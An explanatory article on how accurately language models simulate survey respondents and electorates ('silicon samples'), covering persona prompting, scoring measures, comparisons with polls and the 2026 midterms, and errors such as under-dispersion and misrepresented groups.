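# How accurately language models simulate human populations, and why it matters for risk

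## What does it mean for a language model to simulate a population?

A language model is a computer program that calculates how likely each possible next word is, given the words before it. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models. Since about 2022, researchers have used these models in place of people. They describe a person to the model, ask it a survey question, record the answer, and repeat this with thousands of other descriptions. The set of answers is called a *silicon sample*, and researchers hope it resembles what a real survey of such people would find. Political scientists, psychologists, economists and market researchers have all tried this. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (Lam, Voo and Ma, 2026) counted 75 preprints that used the method substantively between January 2023 and mid-2026.

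In an ordinary survey, a few hundred or a few thousand people who resemble a larger population answer the same questions, which are usually multiple-choice. The main result is the *topline*, the percentage of the whole sample that gives each answer. Collecting the answers takes weeks and costs a lot. Lam and colleagues estimate that they paid about $600 to generate thirty simulated versions of each of 2,012 Singaporean respondents with GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model from March 2026.

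### From next words to survey answers

Language models process text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. At each step, a model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, based on the text so far. *Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2023) gives a simple example: after "Can you come", "home" is likely and "bananas" is not, but after "Can you eat", the reverse is true.

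Survey answers work the same way. Given the unfinished sentence "In 2016, I voted for", a model puts some probability on Donald Trump's name and some on Hillary Clinton's, and a researcher can read these probabilities as a forecast. If a few sentences before it describe the speaker as a conservative who goes to church every week, the probability of Trump's name should go up. Text that specifies which person the model should answer as is called a *persona prompt*. It changes only the text that the prediction starts from, not the model. It works to the extent that opinions go with descriptions of people in the training text, which is written by and about many kinds of people, as they do in the real population.

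How researchers extract a model's predicted distribution of answers affects how accurate the model appears. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024) compares three methods: reading the token probabilities directly, having the model write out 30 answers in a row, and asking it to state percentages. When the prompt gave the exact chance of heads for a coin, the token probabilities were still badly wrong, while the written-out flips and stated percentages were much closer. On real opinion data, GPT-4's token probabilities missed the human distributions by 0.55, on a scale where 0 is a perfect match and 1 is a total mismatch. Treating every option as equally popular scored 0.36. GPT-4 scored 0.28 with written-out answers and 0.23 with stated percentages. GPT-4 is now an old model, but a newer model's poor score may also reflect how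 the researcher asked.

Part of the trouble comes from instruction tuning, which turns a raw text predictor into an assistant that follows requests. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) built *SimBench*, a collection of 20 datasets for testing simulations, and found that token probabilities work reasonably well for raw models but often do worse than uniform guessing for tuned ones. They therefore asked the tuned models to "estimate what percentage of your group would choose each option".

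### The origin of silicon sampling

The name "silicon sampling" comes from Argyle and colleagues, who worked with GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. Critics had already shown that such models reproduce human prejudices. Argyle and colleagues argued that a model contains many biases rather than one, each tied to a kind of person, so the right description could draw out the attitudes of a group such as Black immigrants or Republican women. They defined *algorithmic fidelity* as how closely the relationships between ideas, attitudes and social circumstances in a model match those in human groups.

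There was an obvious objection. People who write on the internet are not a fair cross-section of anybody. The answer Argyle and colleagues gave is a piece of probability arithmetic:

P(vote) = sum over all personas of P(vote | persona) × P(persona)

The model supplies only the first factor, the chance of a vote given a description. The researcher takes the second factor, how common each description is, from a real, representative survey. The skewed mix of internet writers then doesn't affect the result, provided the model gets the first factor right.

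Whether a language model simulates a population is an empirical question, and "Out of One, Many" proposes four criteria for answering it. Readers should be unable to tell the model's texts from human ones. They should be able to work out the traits of the persona the model was given from its answer. The answer should follow naturally from the persona in tone and content. The links between traits, opinions and behavior should match those in human data. The paper sets no numerical pass mark for any of these criteria, which leaves much to judgment.

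The best-known test used data from the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey, to write a short first-person backstory for each participant, giving their race, gender, age, ideology, party, church attendance and a few other facts. GPT-3 then completed a sentence about how that person voted. Its average probability of a vote for Mitt Romney in 2012 was 39.1%, compared with a 40.4% vote share among the human participants. For Trump, it was 43.2% compared with 47.7% in 2016, and 47.2% compared with 41.2% in 2020. When the researchers rounded each probability to a single vote, that vote matched the participant's own in 85% to 89% of cases.

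Those results established the field, but they have two limitations. GPT-3's training text ended in 2019, so only the 2020 election counts as an *out-of-sample test*, a test on results that did not exist when the model was trained. The topline error for 2020 was the largest of the three elections. The backstories also included party and ideology, and much of the success probably came from predicting that people would vote for their own party. The match was 97% among strong partisans but between 53% and 62% among pure independents, not far above chance. Argyle and colleagues said they did not expect to match individuals, and they warned that models with such fidelity could help someone target groups for manipulation or fraud.

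These numbers are now out of date. Later work has applied the idea to far stronger models and to subjects well beyond voting, such as John Horton's simulated economic agents. Progress has been uneven. Using GPT-5.4, Lam and colleagues still found that the simulated population's averages were only "moderately faithful" and that its opinions varied too little.

### Ways to build a simulation

**Persona prompts from census-like data** remain the standard method. The researcher draws personas in the same proportions as the real population, asks the model the question once per persona, and tallies the answers. In *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) drew 1,000 personas for every US state from Census Bureau figures on age, sex, race and state. They used joint figures, which give the share of each combination of traits, because randomly mixing separate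 totals for each trait produces people who hardly exist, such as someone who earns $500,000 and cannot afford health insurance. Most researchers start a fresh session for every persona so that earlier answers cannot affect later ones; 66 of the 75 preprints that Lam and colleagues reviewed used such small, separate requests. Asking for many answers in one request halved their bill without reducing accuracy.

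A persona built from four demographic facts has little detail, so researchers often have a model invent the rest. In *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (2025), for example, a model adds details to census data. Li and colleagues found that the more of the persona a model had written, the further the simulated electorate drifted to the left. In one run, every state voted Democratic in the simulated 2024 presidential election. Personas built only from census data came closest to the real result.

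A simulated population can closely match the demographic mix of a real one. Song and Hong (2026), in *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data*, compared a million invented Koreans, published by the chip company NVIDIA, with the national resident register. When people were grouped by sex, age band and province, no group's share was off by more than 1.81 percentage points. But even a perfect mix of personas does not help if the simulated women in their thirties in Seoul answer differently from the real ones.

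A **digital twin** simulates one real person, using a persona prompt that holds detailed data about them, such as earlier survey answers or an interview. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (Anthis, Liu et al., 2025) describes a project that interviewed 1,052 Americans for one to two hours each and gave the model the full transcripts. The researchers can then compare each twin's answers with the real person's.

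**Fine-tuning on human answers** changes the model itself, not just the prompt. Researchers continue training the model on records of what people answered or did, so that its probabilities move toward the human ones. One project that Anthis and colleagues cite used data from 160 psychological experiments. Before fine-tuning, a model's answers can be very different from people's. In *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026), the answers that the untuned model generated had no overlap with the real ones on about 30% of the questions.

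In a **direct forecast**, the researcher treats the model as an expert and asks it what share of a group would agree, or how a study will turn out, without simulating individual people. Anthis and colleagues recommend this as a guard against sycophancy, the tendency of assistants to say what pleases the user. The boundary between forecasting and simulating people is not sharp. *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* (2026) picks personas that match a group and then asks each one for a whole set of percentages.

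### How to score the match

Suppose a survey asks whether people agree with a proposal, and a silicon sample answers the same question (the figures are invented).

| Answer | Real people | Simulated people | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree | 50% | 70% | +20 |
| Neither | 30% | 25% | −5 |
| Disagree | 20% | 5% | −15 |

The simulation has the order right. Whether it is any good depends on the measure.

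*Mean absolute error* on toplines is the average size of the gaps, ignoring their signs. Here it is (20 + 5 + 15) / 3, or 13.3 points. For the three elections in Argyle and colleagues, the gaps of 1.3, 4.5 and 6.0 points average 3.9. The measure is easy to understand, but it makes a model look more accurate on questions with many options, because the same total error is averaged over more of them.

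*Total variation distance* avoids that. It is half the sum of the absolute gaps:

TVD = ½ × (20 + 5 + 15) = 20 points, or 0.20

The sum of the differences is halved because every extra point on one answer is a missing point on another. Here, one in five simulated people would have to switch answers to reproduce the real result. Song and Hong explain that the combined share of any set of answers can be off by at most the total variation distance. Someone who knew nothing and guessed a third for each answer would be only 16.7 points off, closer to the truth than this simulation, even though the simulation ranks the answers correctly. The SimBench score also compares simulations with a uniform guess.

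*Correlation* measures whether two sets of numbers rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1. The correlation between the two columns of percentages above is 0.9996, which is almost perfect. D'Ecclesiis, Castellacci and Ahmadi (2026) note in *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* that correlation does not measure whether the average level is right. It also does not detect exaggerated differences. The meaning of a high correlation also depends on what the researchers correlated, which could be answer options, questions, countries, people or experiments.

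The *ratio of standard deviations* divides the standard deviation (SD) of the simulated answers, a measure of how widely they spread, by that of the real answers. If "agree" counts as 3, "neither" as 2 and "disagree" as 1, the real answers have an SD of 0.78 and the simulated ones 0.57, a ratio of 0.73. If the ratio is below 1, the simulated people resemble each other too much, which is called *under-dispersion*. A ratio near 1 doesn't prove that the simulation is good, since D'Ecclesiis and colleagues point out that random noise also widens the spread.

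The last measure is the *treatment effect*, the average change in an outcome that an intervention causes, measured against a comparison group. Suppose a leaflet raises agreement among real people from 50% to 54%. A simulation in which agreement rises from 70% to 74% gets the effect right, even though its levels are 20 points too high. If simulated agreement instead rises from 50% to 62%, the starting level is right but the effect is three times too large. Researchers often express effects in SDs to compare studies, and under-dispersion then inflates the simulated effect. If the simulated SD is 0.73 times the real one, the same change looks more than a third larger.

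### Accurate about what?

"The simulation is accurate" can therefore mean four different things.

Simulating a population can mean getting the **average** for the whole population right. This is the easiest standard to meet, because errors in different groups can cancel. If a simulation overstates support among young people by ten points and understates it by ten points among an equal number of older people, its overall average is still correct.

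Measuring accuracy within a **group** removes that protection. The *subgroup error*, the gap between simulated and real percentages within one group, is ten points in both halves of that example. A simulation can also get the order of groups right but their levels wrong. D'Ecclesiis and colleagues found silicon samples that ranked age and education groups correctly by their attitudes to AI but got the levels wrong.

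Accuracy about an **individual** is harder still, because people who share a description disagree with one another. *Answering the persona, not the person* (Suchecki and Florès, 2026) simulated 14,000 Europeans, each from the traits and values of one real respondent. The answers of the two models tested correlated 0.59 and 0.55 with the typical answer for the profile, but only 0.28 and 0.26 with the actual person's answers. Real people's answers correlated 0.44 with the typical answer, so the models followed it more closely than the people they simulated did. Claims about individuals also need a baseline for comparison. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) provides one, a lookup table that returns the most common answer among real people with the same demographics.

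Finally, accuracy can concern the **effect of an intervention**. A government needs this kind of accuracy to predict whether a letter will get people to pay their taxes, and a propagandist needs it to choose between two slogans. The researcher simulates the population with and without the message and subtracts one result from the other, which makes the task easier because any error that is the same in both simulations cancels out. But the task is also harder in one respect, because ordinary text is full of evidence about who holds which opinion, and a model could learn all of that while learning little about what changes people's minds.

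## How closely do simulated respondents match real polls and elections?

Polling organizations are well placed to check silicon samples because they can ask real people the same questions. The Pew Research Center, a nonprofit that surveys the American public, did so in September 2026. In *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, Smith and five colleagues (2026) compared digital twins with high-quality polls and concluded that the twins estimated public opinion poorly. The errors were especially large for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. According to one chapter, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, the twins tended to exaggerate the differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal. The second error is a serious problem in practice because someone who reads that almost everyone agrees has little reason to survey real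 people.

Whether a simulation's error is large depends on how accurate real polls are. Some answers can be checked against an official record, such as the 2020 vote count, which the Pew Research Center (2023) gives as an example of a benchmark. Opinions have no such record, so researchers compare a simulated poll with a real one, but a second real poll wouldn't match the first exactly either. If half the public approves of something, a random sample of 1,000 people will miss that share by about 1.3 points on average by chance. A simulation that comes this close is about as accurate as a new poll of that size.

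### Familiar questions and new ones

The most detailed public series of tests comes from Verasight, an American company that sells surveys of real people and so benefits if simulated respondents look inaccurate. In its favor, it publishes its prompts and question wordings, and it reported a clear improvement when it built a better simulation.

The series began with *Your Polls On ChatGPT* (Morris, 2025), which took 1,500 American adults whom Verasight had surveyed in June 2025, wrote a persona prompt from each one's demographic and political traits, and asked several OpenAI models to answer as that person. The average error on Trump's job approval ranged from 4 to 23 points, depending on the model. The best model, GPT-4o-mini, put approval at 39% and disapproval at 60%, compared with 42% and 55% among the real respondents. Those overall figures are tolerably close, but the same model put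 disapproval among Black respondents at 85% when the real figure was 70%, and it misclassified roughly a fifth of the people who disapproved of Trump as supporters.

Morris also asked about a little-discussed proposal to limit local zoning rules so that developers could build more homes.

| Answer | Real people | Simulated people |
|---|---|---|
| Limit the zoning rules | 28% | 59% |
| Keep them unchanged | 43% | 41% |
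| Don't know | 29% | 0% |

The simulation reversed the result. It was nearly right about how many people wanted to keep the rules. Almost all the error arose because the model never answered "don't know" and overestimated the supporters' share by about the share of people who had no opinion. A campaign that relied on this poll would have believed it had a majority when just over a quarter of the public supported it.

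A single question is weak evidence, so Verasight invited pollsters and market researchers to submit their own. In *Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?*, Morris and Leff (2026) asked 2,000 adults these questions and used GPT-5.2 to simulate the same people's answers. Across 52 single-answer questions, the average error was 14.5 percentage points per answer option. The questions had about six options each, so the average option drew about 17% of the real answers, and the average error was almost as large as the share being estimated.

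The simulation was most accurate on political questions, with an average error of 12.1 points, and least accurate on health care, with 23.4. It was only 2.5 points off on whether it is acceptable to restrict Black Lives Matter protests, and 3.8 points off on whether people would visit a theme park called "Trump Land". The theme park question was surely new to the model, but a person's 2024 vote, which was in the persona prompt, strongly predicts the answer. The error was 30 points on whether people had received inadequate medical care, which a list of demographic traits doesn't reveal, and 33 points on whether employers respect online degrees.

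The model did so badly on questions that let people select several answers that Morris and Leff left them out of the averages. One of these questions asked which animals the respondent could beat in an unarmed fight. Across all such questions, the model never selected 24 of the 77 options for any simulated respondent, including one that 40% of real people chose.

### Verasight's strongest simulation

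These early tests were open to the objection that Verasight had used a crude version of the method. Morris, Leff and Enns (2026), in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, therefore tried to build the best simulated poll they could, which they named THESEUS. It works in four steps:

1. It draws 1,000 anonymous people from Census Bureau records, with their age, sex, race, education, income and place of residence.
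2. Statistical models trained on about 15,000 real Verasight interviews fill in what the census doesn't ask, such as party, ideology and 2024 vote.
3. GPT-5.4 reads each profile and gives a probability for every answer to 16 questions, so that a simulated person may be 65% likely to approve of Trump.
4. Weights adjust the sample to match known population totals, as in an ordinary poll.

The average error fell to 6.6 points. The spread between questions was wide.

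| Question | Average error per answer, in points |
|---|---|
| Vote for Congress, by party | 1.8 |
| Trump's job approval | 2.1 |
| Easier immigration for high-skill workers | 4.1 |
| Whether military action in Iran is a good use of taxpayers' money | 4.6 |
| New tariffs | 5.3 |
| Statehood for Washington, DC | 8.8 |
| Deporting all undocumented immigrants | 9.2 |
| Trade-offs in the federal budget | 11.0 |
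| How much people had heard about the US strike in Venezuela | 12.8 |

For the top two questions, the simulation's error is close to the sampling error of a real poll of 1,000 people. Morris and colleagues rightly call this "genuinely impressive". They also point out that pollsters have already published thousands of results on exactly these questions, so the simulation adds little to what a newspaper reader already knows.

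They describe the pattern mainly as a difference between familiar and new questions, which is broadly right but doesn't fit the table perfectly. Deportation was a central promise of Trump's campaign and DC statehood is an old dispute, yet the simulation missed both by about nine points. The error was half as large for the action in Iran, which was recent. Whether party loyalty determines the answer seems to matter at least as much. Morris and colleagues calculate that party, ideology and past vote account for more than 95% of the variation in presidential approval and voting intention. These factors account for much less of the variation in whether people have been following the news from Venezuela.

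The results for party groups were inaccurate even where the overall results were good. The average error over the 16 questions was 13.8 points among Democrats, 11.7 among Republicans and 10.4 among independents, and these errors partly canceled out in the total. The simulated partisans' answers were too close to an even split. In Pew's test, by contrast, the differences between groups were too large, so the method does not always err in the same direction.

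### What happens when researchers add more

Simulating more people barely reduces the error. When Morris and colleagues raised the number of personas from 500 to 5,000, the average error went from 6.8 to 6.7 points. In a real survey, interviewing more people reduces the error because chance differences between samples average out. But the remaining error in a simulation comes from the model and the imputed traits, and every additional persona has the same flaws. So a vendor's claim to have simulated a million consumers is not evidence of accuracy.

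More information about each person helps less than one would expect. Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report II* added records of whether people had voted in past elections and their answers to an attitude question, and switched to GPT-5. Predictions of the midterm vote improved, but those of Trump's approval got worse. In the first experiment, Morris gave the model 50 real respondents and their answers as examples, and the average error rose from 4 to 6 points.

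Adding live news also backfired when Morris and colleagues put a briefing on current events and an estimate of national opinion into each persona prompt. The simulated respondents treated the briefing as an instruction about how to answer and converged on the national figure, which erased the differences between them. The researchers got better results, especially on recent events, by asking the model to forecast the national result directly and shifting every respondent's probabilities halfway toward that forecast. However, this means the poll's results come partly from the direct forecast rather than from the simulated respondents.

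The largest gain came from simply asking the model to reason step by step about the person's party, ideology and media habits before answering, which cut the average error from about 8.0 to 6.7 points. Combining a GPT model with a Claude model made almost no difference, which suggests that models from different companies make many of the same errors.

All of these figures also depend on details that shouldn't matter. Kennedy, Shor and Austin (2026) found that presenting the same facts about respondents in a different order could move a topline result by ten points or more, so a simulation that is off by 2 points with one ordering might be off by 12 with another.

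### The 2026 midterm elections

Most of these comparisons have a weakness that favors the simulation. If a model's training text includes the result of an election or poll, the model may reproduce it from memory, and a good score is then weak evidence of how well it would predict the next one. Morris cites a 2024 study in which simulated voters reproduced the 2020 presidential result in each state with a correlation above 0.9, but that result was widely available online by then. Testing a model on results that were not in its training text avoids this problem.

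For Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?*, published two weeks after the midterm elections of November 3, 2026, Morris, Leff and Enns simulated voters in 14 competitive Senate races. They drew 1,000 personas per state from a detailed table of the population, adjusted to fit the 2024 election result and Pew's 2026 figures on party identification. GPT-6-sol, a recent OpenAI model, gave the probability that each persona would vote for either candidate. The researchers froze the forecasts five weeks before the election and compared how well they and polling averages from the same time predicted the margin, which is the winner's lead in percentage points.

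They scored the forecasts by *root-mean-square error*, the square root of the average squared error across races. This measure counts one large miss for more than several small ones. The third row below is calculated from the first two.

| Measure | Simulated voters | Polling averages |
|---|---|---|
| Root-mean-square error of the margin, in points | 8.3 | 6.4 |
| Average lean toward Republicans, in points | 5.7 | 3.8 |
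| Error that remains without the lean, in points | 6.0 | 5.1 |
| Winners called correctly, out of 14 | 9 | 10 |

The polls were somewhat more accurate than the simulated voters, but they picked the winner in only one more race. Most of the gap in accuracy comes from the simulated voters' stronger lean toward Republicans. Without that lean, they would have been less than one point worse than the polls. Errors on the margin also look larger than the errors per answer in the earlier tests. If a candidate's true share is four points higher than predicted and the opponent's is four points lower, the margin is off by eight.

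A lot can change in the last five weeks of a campaign, so later polls had an easier task. Stevenson (2026), in *Best and worst pollsters in GOP midterms bloodbath*, checked the final polls of five organizations in the six Senate races that forecasters considered toss-ups, all of which Democrats won. The average error on the margin ranged from 2.1 points for the *New York Times* and Siena to 7.15 for Emerson. These are plain averages over fewer races, so they aren't directly comparable with Verasight's numbers, but they show that "as good as a poll" can imply very different levels of accuracy depending on the pollster.

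Both the polls and the simulation underestimated Democrats. For the polls, Morris (2026), in *The bad news — and good news — about how the polls did*, mostly blames turnout, arguing that pollsters reached a politically representative set of people but guessed wrong about which of them would vote. The simulated voters did worst among young people, independents and people who hadn't voted in 2024. A loyal Republican's persona almost determines the answer, but for a 22-year-old who didn't vote in 2024, the model probably had little information besides the 2024 result. Compared with a large survey of actual voters, the simulation got the direction of most group differences right, with a correlation of 0.79, but made them too small.

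Verasight considers elections arguably the best case for silicon samples, because party explains so much of the vote. *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (2026) gives a reason to expect elections to be harder to simulate than attitudes to issues, because those attitudes are relatively stable, whereas an election forecast must follow quickly changing views of particular candidates. Both points seem right, but for different voters. Party loyalty makes most votes easy to predict, but the few that change decide close races.

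In *Polling Without People*, Jonaitis, Corcoran and colleagues (2026) simulated the elections to the House of Representatives. They gave their personas biographies, memories of important events and, for some, news to read. The model then followed the stages by which people are thought to answer a survey question, first for turnout and then for choice of candidate. Compared with using personas that had only demographic traits, this method moved the estimate toward the Democrats, as the polls suggested it should, but too far. The simulated Democratic lead was 18.7 points, compared with 8.7 in the polling average. Jonaitis and colleagues named leftward bias as one of the method's persistent problems.

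The election made this forecast look better. Ten days after the vote, Morris estimated that the Democrats were on track to win the national House vote by about 14 points. The simulation had therefore overestimated their margin by about five points, and the polls had underestimated it by about five. The simulation had seemed ten points wrong only because it was compared with the polls. Still, this is a single, very uncertain national estimate, and a method that always leans left will do well in any year when the country votes further left than expected.

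In the same election, one of the two tests leaned toward the Republicans and the other toward the Democrats, which also counts against the idea that simulated electorates always lean left. The tests covered different races and used different personas, and such design choices seem to matter as much as any bias in the model.

A less formal experiment shows how much chatbots depend on real polls when they forecast elections. Two weeks before the vote, Wheeler asked ten chatbots who would win (*I Asked Ten AIs to Call the Midterms*, 2026). After reading polls and betting markets, all ten predicted a Democratic Senate. Without that material, six said Republicans would keep it. Democrats ended up with a majority of 56 seats to 44.

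### The case for simulated polls

Supporters of simulated respondents can point to problems with ordinary polling. Verasight estimates that only 0.5% to 2% of Americans complete an interview when a pollster calls or texts them, and those who do may differ from those who don't. The Pew Research Center has also acknowledged that bad actors now use AI to fake survey responses at scale. Human polls cost more every year and may become less accurate.

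Many races also have no polls. In *Predicting Political Outcomes*, dbarkhuff promotes "synthetic polling" for these races as a supplement to real surveys. With no polling average to beat, a simulation would have to do better than a simple calculation from past results in the same district, which is a lower bar. But races without polls tend to get little news coverage, so a model will have little information about the candidates.

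Some researchers argue that simulating individuals is the problem. *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (2026) reports that asking a model directly for a group's distribution of answers works better than having it answer as one person at a time. The errors also varied predictably between questions and demographic groups. If this pattern holds, pollsters could use the model where it tends to be accurate and spend their interview budget on the other questions and groups. This proposal is more modest than replacing polls, and it fits Verasight's results well.

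Companies make larger claims. YouGov (2026), one of the best-known pollsters, now advertises its own digital twins, and Gallup has begun to study the technology. StatSocial claims an average error of 3.3 points in its *Digital Twins Validation Benchmark Study 2*, with results in under two hours. The company says its twins draw on the behavior, interests and demographics of more than 150 million American adults. It advertises "probability-panel accuracy", but its error is slightly above the 1 to 3 points it gives as typical for probability panels, which are recruited by random selection. It puts the typical error for online panels of volunteers at 5 to 6 points.

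The more serious problem is that StatSocial scored the twins against published studies by Pew, Gallup, Nielsen, the Census Bureau, the Federal Reserve and others, which may well have been in the language model's training data. The average also depends on which questions are included. Errors for a single system, THESEUS, ranged from 1.8 to 12.8 points, so anyone who selected its best questions could advertise it as equal to a good poll. A buyer would learn more from predictions the company published before the real survey took place. Verasight has set up another test of this kind by generating answers to several questions from the 2026 Cooperative Election Study, a large academic survey whose results were not yet out.

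*AI polls are fake polls* raises an objection that would remain even if simulated samples scored better. It argues that polls are meant to collect new data about what people think, and a silicon sample collects none. The sample is a model, like an election forecast, and calling its output a poll misleads people about where the numbers come from. Morris and colleagues similarly call simulated samples predictions, not measurements. The distinction matters most when opinion shifts for reasons nobody foresaw. A poll can detect such a shift even if the pollster can't explain it, whereas a model has to infer it from data it already has.

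*PoSSUM* (2025) tries to meet this objection by giving the model fresh evidence. It quotes an anonymous reviewer who complained that a model of this sort "does not learn, not from people, and not now". In PoSSUM, a language model reads recent posts by real social media users and infers how each of them would fill in a questionnaire. Quotas for different kinds of people partly correct for the skewed mix of users on a platform. The developers ran it during the 2024 presidential campaign, when the choice of candidates was new to the model. This approach collects new data from real people, but only from those who post, and it loses some of the appeal of simulation, which was supposed to work without collecting such data.

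## What do simulated populations get wrong about groups and disagreement?

A simulated poll can get the overall result exactly right and still misrepresent the groups that make up the population. Suppose a country consists of three groups of equal size, and half of its people support a proposal. The invented figures below follow an example in *Population Fidelity* (da Silva, Lukk and colleagues, 2026).

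| Support for the proposal | Group A | Group B | Group C | Topline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 30% | 50% | 70% | 50% |
| Simulation with no differences | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Simulation with exaggerated differences | 10% | 50% | 90% | 50% |
| Simulation with misplaced differences | 50% | 70% | 30% | 50% |

Anyone who checked only the overall result would rate all three simulations as perfect. A party that relied on the simulation that misplaced the group differences would give up on group C, where its support is strongest.

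To tell such cases apart, da Silva and colleagues give a simulation three scores, each with a maximum of 1. *Accuracy* is how close each group's simulated answers are to its real ones. *Adaptability* is whether the groups differ from each other by the right amount. *Structure* is whether the pairs of groups that are close together or far apart in the real data are also close or far apart in the simulation. They tested seven recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, and one older one on four questions from the World Values Survey, a long-running international survey, using data from five countries. Across 164 combinations of model version, question and method of asking, the median accuracy was 0.83 and the median structure was 0.06. The simulated groups gave roughly plausible answers, but the differences between them were almost unrelated to the differences between the real groups.

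### Too little disagreement

Simulated people also tend to agree with each other too much, whichever group they belong to. In an early demonstration of this under-dispersion, Bisbee and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT 3.5 answer as participants in the American National Election Studies and rate how warmly they felt toward various social and political groups. According to the summary in *Do LLMs Reproduce the Age Gap in Loneliness?* (2026), the simulated answers could approximate the survey averages but varied less than the human ones.

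The relationships between traits and answers were also unreliable. A researcher might use such data to estimate how much more warmly older people feel toward the police than younger people. *AI-generated survey data*, an overview of the field, reports that 48% of such estimates were wrong and 32% changed sign. In this example, a changed sign would mean concluding that older people feel cooler toward the police when they actually feel warmer.

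Models newer than ChatGPT 3.5 have the same problem. *LLM Survey Simulation, Synthetic Panels, and AI Across the Survey Lifecycle* (2026) describes a working paper by Dalloul and Pfeifer (2026) that compared five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with three surveys of what American households and professional forecasters expect inflation to be. The models came within a percentage point of the average expectation, but their answers covered a narrower range than the survey answers. Even an error of one point is large if people expect inflation of 3%. The spread also matters, because a household that expects 10% inflation may rush to buy a car, while one that expects 2% has no reason to.

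*AI as Respondent* (Peng, Aassve and Cavalli, 2026) measures how much variation is lost in simulated populations. It used surveys in which 5,186 people in China and 5,906 in the United States had rated descriptions of families that varied in income, communication and other features. The variance of the ratings was 2.4 to 2.6 among real people and 1.1 to 2.1 among simulated ones, so the simulated standard deviation was between 0.65 and 0.94 times the real one. The models, which included GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5, also gave too much weight to harmonious relationships and to how much the community respected the family. Someone relying on the simulated ratings would therefore underestimate how much people disagree about what makes a good family and overestimate how conventional their views are.

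Simulating populations with language models doesn't always produce too little variation in answers. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2023) found that earlier models spread their answers more evenly over the options than any human population did. That isn't realistic disagreement either, because a model that picks answers at random also spreads them evenly.

*Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) warns that choosing the prompt that best predicts individual people's answers can make the distribution of answers less accurate. Suppose 60% of a group favors a policy. A simulation that answers "favor" for every member will be right 60% of the time, but it turns a 60–40 split into unanimity. A simulation that assigns answers at random in the correct proportions will be right only 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 +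 0.4 × 0.4), even though it preserves the split.

### Misrepresented groups

Simulated answers can vary too little within a group, making its members seem like a single type of person. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2025) compared people's answers to nine questions with those of models prompted to take on the same demographic identities, and concluded that models may "misportray and flatten" identity groups. A model misportrays a group if its answers are not the ones that members give, and flattens the group if it leaves out the range of members' views. A simulation could flatten Black women, for example, by leaving out everyone who disagrees with their average view, even if it got that average exactly right.

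Stereotypes can also enter a simulation through its personas, before the model answers any survey questions. *A Tale of Two Identities* compared 1,512 personas written by GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek v2.5 with texts by human authors. The models overemphasized racial markers and overused culturally coded language. Researchers who have a model fill out their personas therefore risk including caricatures in the prompt.

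*When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto, 2026) is the broadest recent test of group accuracy. It compared three leading models with ten high-quality surveys from the United States and Canada, covering health, employment, crime, politics, technology use, education and values. Given persona prompts, the models answered as groups defined by sex, age, education, race or ethnicity, income and employment. Their answers were less accurate than assigning every group the average answer of the whole survey.

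The overall survey result is a hard baseline to beat, because on most questions most groups are not far from it. *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (2026) found that, on 36 opinion questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, the overall result was as informative about a group's answer as interviews with 36 of its members. For party groups in a set of new polls, where Democrats and Republicans are often far apart, it was only as informative as 11 interviews. On an evenly split question, a random sample of 36 people has a standard error of about 8 percentage points, and a sample of 11 has one of about 15. Simulated group answers have to be more accurate than that to improve on the overall result.

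The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, since only someone who has already run the survey has its average. A model could also do worse than the average just by getting the overall level wrong, even if it had the differences between groups right. But the structure score in Population Fidelity tests those differences separately, and it was close to zero. In the same test, the average answer matched or beat the models' accuracy in 157 of 164 cases. Matt Ratto worked on both studies, so they are not fully independent. The structure score probably also makes the models look somewhat worse than they are, because the researchers divided respondents into as many as 687 groups by country, survey year, sex, age, education, employment and marital status. Groups that narrow may contain few real people, so their answers differ partly by chance, which no model can predict.

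The models are systematically less accurate for some groups. Ratto found lower accuracy for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities. *Fairness in LLM-Generated Surveys* (2025) had reported a similar pattern for Llama-13B, an older model that was less accurate for women, older people, the less educated and the lower social classes. In *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (2026), Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues asked two small models 31 questions with and without a persona that listed up to eight traits of a real American. Adding the persona did not clearly improve the answers overall and often made them worse. Results for most questions barely changed, and the harm was concentrated in a few questions and in underrepresented groups.

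The subject of the question matters too. Ratto found that the models erased real differences between groups on some questions about access to services and other lived experience. Whether someone can get a doctor's appointment depends on the facts of that person's life, which a model can easily miss when it guesses from a list of traits, as it would for an opinion. This is a serious problem for anyone designing health or employment services, who needs to know what access the worst-served people have.

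### Are group differences exaggerated or compressed?

Published results seem to conflict on whether simulation understates or exaggerates the differences between groups. Peng and colleagues found that it reduced these differences and removed one between men's and women's ratings. *Necessary for What?* (2026) also reports smaller differences, in two American surveys about economic inequality and national identity. But Chen and colleagues, who tested two Claude and two Llama models, found gaps between groups two to four times as large as the real ones.

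Part of the conflict comes from the choice of measure. One of the measures that Chen and colleagues used is the share of all variation in answers that group membership explains. Among real Americans, political leaning explains about 1.5% of the variation in confidence in banks. Among simulated ones, it explained up to about 67%. This share can rise without the groups moving apart, because it also rises when the members of each group agree with one another too much. For two groups of equal size with the same standard deviation, it is:

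share explained = (gap / 2)² / ((gap / 2)² + SD²)

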